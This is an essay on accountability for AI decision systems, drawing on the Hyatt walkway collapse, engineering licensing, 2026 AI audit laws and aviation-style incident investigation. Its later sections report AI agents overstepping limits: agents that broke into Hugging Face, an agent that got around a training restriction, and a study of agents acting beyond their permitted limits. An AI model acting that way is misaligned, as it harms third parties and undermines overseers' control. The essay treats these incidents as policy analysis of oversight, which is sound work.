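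The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, both hung from the roof on the same six steel rods, and a nut under each beam passed that walkway's weight to the rod. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and another to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. The rods from the roof would carry the same weight as before, but the nuts under the fourth-floor beams would carry twice as much because they would support both walkways.

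Even in the original design, the connections between beam and rod had only about 60% of the strength that the city's building code required. Doubling the load reduced this to about 30%. The Bureau estimated from a television crew's recording that 63 people were on the two walkways when they fell. The most heavily loaded fourth-floor connection was then carrying 31% of the load that a connection built to the code should have withstood. The Bureau concluded that the original design, although it broke the code, would have held that evening.

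The engineers had several chances to notice the problem. When a technician at the engineering firm asked about the change, Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". When an architect asked too, Duncan assured him that the new arrangement was sound, though Duncan had not done the calculations. After the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid the firm to check the whole atrium. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, who had put his seal on the drawings, promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

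Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld the decision in 1988. The engineers had argued that firms like theirs customarily let the fabricator design such connections. But their drawings had not told Havens to do so, and Havens thought the engineers had already designed them. The court ruled that custom could not override the law. Under Missouri law, an engineer who sealed any of a project's drawings answered for the whole project, except for specific parts disclaimed in an attached statement the engineer had signed. Gillum had disclaimed nothing, so he answered for Duncan's failures as well as his own.

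The court added that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen, because they had already breached their duty when the builders used the defective design. A similar rule would be useful for decision systems, whose harm can stay hidden for years. It would let a licensing board act against someone who approved an untested benefits model without waiting for people to be evicted.

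### Signing for an AI system

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. At the benefits office, an outside company might have trained the language model that reads claimants' letters. A supplier built the flagging model, the tax office provides the income records, managers set the number of flags, and case workers suspend the payments. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in a 1980 paper on public officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996).

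Each contributor to such a system can truthfully deny responsibility. In the fault tree for the benefits office, a claimant loses a month's money only if several steps go wrong, so each person can point to a failure in someone else's step. Missouri avoids this by giving one engineer a duty that cannot be delegated. Missouri Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2026) requires engineers in the state to seal all their final technical submissions.

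An engineer at the benefits office could sign a statement that the office uses the model only for specified kinds of claim, that case workers hear from claimants before suspending payments, and that the latest payslip check put wrongful suspensions below 5%. The engineer could verify all three without understanding the model's weights.

Nobody can calculate a language model's behavior the way an engineer can calculate the strength of a connection. That limits what anyone can sign for, but signing is still useful. The licensing authorities found Duncan guilty of misconduct for telling the architects that a connection was safe when he did not know whether it was, not for failing to understand steel. A signer who vouched for an error rate that nobody had measured would be doing the same.

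The disclaimer rule would also be useful. If the office's engineer disclaimed the language model and its supplier refused to sign for it, the office would know before launch that nobody answered for the model. The office might then let the model sort letters but not influence suspensions.

The person who signs must also have the power to refuse. Before the Quebec Bridge fell, an inspector reported bent members, but the contractor's chief engineer insisted that work continue. A signer at the benefits office who could not delay a launch would take the blame for decisions that other people controlled.

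### Licensing software engineers

American licensing bodies tried to bring software engineers into this system. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that the society developed a licensing exam with the Texas engineering board and two organisations for electrical and computer engineers. NCEES, the council that runs such exams, first offered it in 2013. The first five sittings had 81 candidates in total, and only 19 people registered in April 2018. NCEES ended the exam after the April 2019 sitting.

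According to IEEE-USA InSight, one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, which the education of many competent software engineers had not prepared them for. For those who could pass the general exam, it recommended the computer engineering exam as an alternative, since that exam also covers software design.

The lack of a legal requirement probably mattered more. A structural engineer needs a licence because the law reserves certain work for licensed engineers, whereas most software companies can hire people without one. Missouri's licensing law, as the Hyatt court described it, also exempted manufacturers' full-time employees when they did engineering on their employer's own products. If a state licensed software engineers but had a similar exemption for software, an AI company's staff could still design a benefits model without a licence.

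The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed licensing in 1999 for a more basic reason. It thought that knowledge of software engineering was too immature for a licence to assure the public of anything. This objection is stronger for machine learning, where engineers are still arguing about which tests to require. But a licence is also useful because a board can revoke it if the holder vouches for work that nobody checked. The exam's failure shows that few engineers wanted an optional licence, but not what would happen if the law required a licensed person to approve systems that stop benefit payments.

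### The moral crumple zone

Without someone like Gillum who must answer for the whole system, blame often falls on the last person to touch it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it.

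One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light depended on the signal sent to the valve and not on its position. Many early accounts still blamed the operators. After the Uber death in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company.

The case workers at the benefits office could easily end up in this position. Suppose they receive 1,000 flags a month and need half an hour to check each one properly, or 500 hours in total. Their managers allow ten minutes per flag, or about 167 hours. They can therefore check about a third of the flags properly and have to approve or reject the rest on trust. If a newspaper later reports a wrongful suspension, the file will contain the case worker's name but not that of the manager who set the ten-minute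 limit.

Kroll and colleagues see the same tendency when AI developers rely on users to monitor a model or interpret its reasoning.

Elish's idea can also excuse too much. A case worker who suspends payments all day without opening any files has done something wrong, whatever the software recommended. Before blaming the case worker, an investigator should ask whether they had the time, information and authority to do better, which they usually don't have at ten minutes per flag.

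### Laws on outside audits

Legislators have so far mostly chosen outside checks on AI companies over licensing their engineers. Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of companies that build the most capable models. DLA Piper (2026) notes that it otherwise closely resembles laws in California and New York.

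The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes it with redactions for trade secrets and security.

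California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency must develop criteria by 2028 for recognising expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows one of the standards the agency identifies is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls this a first-in-the-nation framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

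The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or carry out the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must sign their reports, and they may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. The state can take auditors off the register if they break the rules, which makes registration the nearest equivalent in these laws to an engineer's licence.

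On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce the accord, though NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

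| | Who has to take part | What the auditor checks | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Compliance with the law and with the developer's own safety framework | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Risks, using methods that the auditor proposes to the state | The auditor can lose state recognition |
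| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells the audits it covers | No new requirements for AI systems | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
| White House accord | The six signatories | Probably the controls that each company designs | None in law |

None of these arrangements gives auditors a fixed safety standard to check a system against. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published rules that the company did not write. Illinois requires the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those govern how the auditor works, not how safe a model should be. The developer writes its own framework and chooses the thresholds in it, so, as with EN 18286, it can comply even if its safety targets are weak.

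An audit of this kind could still find some problems. Carlucci and colleagues found that published documents from AI companies named nobody who could pause a system. An Illinois auditor must assess whether the developer has appointed senior staff to implement its commitments and given them enough power, so the auditor should notice such a gap. The auditor can also see unpublished records, and a developer must not make materially misleading statements about whether it follows its framework.

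The fines are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the state's attorney general can seek them. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger developers. Bad publicity may worry developers more, but the developer first decides what to redact, and the law gives the attorney general access only to the redacted report.

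The Illinois law also leaves out most of the systems discussed so far. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a frontier model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. Robodebt, which unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion, would not count. The benefits office would have to rely on its own internal audit, perhaps with an FMEA, unless another law required more.

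### How aviation investigates accidents

An audit can show whether a company keeps its promises, but after an accident somebody has to explain what happened. Aviation has the best-known system for this. Under its international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to decide who is to blame or who should pay.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 because the Board often has to criticise that department's agencies. Its investigators can enter the site, take the flight recorders and wreckage, and demand documents. The airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union may contribute experts who know the aircraft, but not lawyers or insurers. Only the Board decides the conclusions.

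The Board then states the probable cause and usually lists contributing factors. It sends recommendations to whoever could prevent a repetition. The aviation regulator may reject a recommendation but must reply within 90 days. Victims can sue for damages and use the facts the Board's investigators collected, but the court may not use the Board's conclusions as evidence.

The Hyatt investigation shows why an investigator's access should be settled in advance. The National Bureau of Standards sent two engineers to Kansas City within four days of the collapse. But lawsuits had already begun, and a court order at first allowed the investigators only to inspect, photograph and measure the debris. They could weigh sections of the walkways and remove pieces for testing only after the parties to the lawsuits agreed and the court gave permission. The bureau published its report after ten months.

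Evidence about a decision system can disappear much faster than physical evidence such as steel. If the benefits office retrains its flagging model after a complaint and overwrites the old version, nobody can rerun the claim on that version. A code could require the office to keep each version of the model, the data it used for each claim, and a record of how long the case worker spent on the file, for as long as the claimant can appeal.

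Kroll and colleagues argue that an accident may have no single root cause, so "probable cause" could be a misleading label when a decision system fails. Investigators can avoid this by stating several causes. If a payment was wrongly suspended, they might report that the office suspended it before hearing from the claimant, that the income record was out of date, and that managers allowed case workers ten minutes per file. They could then address recommendations to the ministry and the office's managers, which a disciplinary hearing for one case worker would not do.

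### Reports, databases and boards

Investigators can only examine incidents they hear about. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients at four hospitals, and several of them died. The manufacturer told some hospitals that an overdose was impossible or that it knew of no other cases, so each hospital could mistake its accident for an isolated event. With a shared record, they would have seen the pattern much sooner.

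The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so some wrongful benefit decisions could qualify. Developers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, and less time for deaths and widespread incidents. The developer must also investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This protects evidence, but the company that built the system still carries out the first investigation and reports to an authority that may penalise it.

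Illinois has a shorter deadline, requiring developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The state will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2029. This is slow, and the summaries may be too general for other developers to learn from.

Public databases are more open. Volunteers and researchers run the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press reports. It is useful for finding examples, but the benefits office could wrongly suspend 300 payments a month and never appear in it if the press didn't cover the errors.

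The reports that do exist are also hard to compare. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 22 reports of AI agents that acted, or tried to act, beyond their permitted limits. The agent continued instead of stopping in 13 cases, and 5 reports did not mention whether it stopped. In 20 cases, the agent's surroundings let the action succeed.

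Bouke therefore wants reports to include blocked attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose two companies each run an agent 100 times and record two incidents. At one, the agent tried to exceed its limits 40 times and safeguards stopped 38 of the attempts. At the other, it tried twice and succeeded both times. A report that counted only incidents would look the same from both companies, although the first most needs to change its agent and the second most needs better safeguards.

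Some researchers want a permanent investigation board. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed independent oversight of important algorithms in 2016, and later a National Algorithms Safety Board. His scheme would combine reviews of plans, continuous monitoring and investigations after failures. But if a board approved a benefits system that later failed, it would have to investigate its own judgement. The National Transportation Safety Board avoids this problem because it doesn't certify aircraft.

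The United States set up a similar board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. It examined major incidents and published its findings, including a severe report on Microsoft in 2024. But it could not compel anyone to provide evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025, while they were investigating an intrusion into American telephone networks. An AI board with the same legal basis could be as easy to close.

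A board is best for investigating a few serious or puzzling failures, because each investigation may take a year, while databases are better for finding patterns among thousands of small failures. A benefits office needs both, since one wrongful suspension would never justify a year's investigation, but a rise in the rate of wrongful suspensions from 5% to 30% would.

### The Hugging Face incident

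OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and what followed shows how well the present arrangements work. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, OpenAI and two non-profit research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports, including METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…*, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The public had an outside account within about six weeks, far sooner than after the Hyatt collapse.

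The outside investigators had less independence than an aviation board has. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand an airline's records, but METR had no legal right to the OpenAI records it needed to study how the agents reasoned. Organisations like METR also depend on AI companies for access to the models they study, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms, though this does not mean METR held anything back.

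Axios reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. It also reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating OpenAI and other AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Neither is an accident investigation of the kind used in aviation, because a senator is not an independent technical body and the Commission's job is to find violations.

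OpenAI did change its practices. By its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. These changes were not enough. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, another agent got around a restriction during training, and OpenAI announced a further pause. It later published its guidelines on safety cases for training. An outside body with the duty to make recommendations might not have prevented the September incident either, but it could have asked in public which recommendations OpenAI had carried out, and could have addressed some to OpenAI's competitors.

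Even if the Illinois law had been in force, it might well not have required a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident generally requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injured nobody could easily fall outside this definition. Bouke reports that a United Nations scientific panel treated the incident as an early warning of loss of human control and called for the kind of reporting that aviation and medicine already have. Aviation investigators study near misses as well as crashes, and AI reporting rules that apply only after someone has died will miss many warnings.

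### Blame and learning

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Partly because of this crash, the United States set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it learns. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

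Similar protection could help at the benefits office. A case worker who realises she has been approving flags without checking them has good reason to keep quiet if she could lose her job for reporting it. If she can report it safely, managers may learn that ten minutes per file is too short. Protection might also reassure the organisations in Martelaro and colleagues' study that were afraid to put hazards in writing.

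But an organisation also needs a reason to act on what it learns, and liability can provide one. Suppose the benefits office wrongly suspends 3,600 payments a year, each suspension costs the claimant $2,000, and a repair costing $1 million a year would prevent them all. The repair would save claimants $7.2 million a year, but if the office never pays compensation, it saves money by doing nothing. If 30% of the claimants win compensation, the office pays $2.16 million a year, so the repair would save it money. If only 10% win, it pays $720,000, which is less than the repair costs.

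Liability works poorly when victims don't know what happened or can't prove it, which is common with decision systems. An inquiry can help them in these cases. Robodebt's victims won a further settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, even though Australian law generally prevents courts from using a witness's testimony to a royal commission against that witness.

Blame and learning still conflict when a person's honest account of a failure could help others but end that person's career. The Hyatt case suggests where to draw the line. To discipline the engineers for gross negligence, the licensing authorities required "conscious indifference to a professional duty", which is more than an honest mistake. By that standard, a case worker who misreads an income record and reports the mistake should keep her job, but an official who tells the ministry that the error rate is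 below 5% when nobody has checked any payslips should lose the right to sign.
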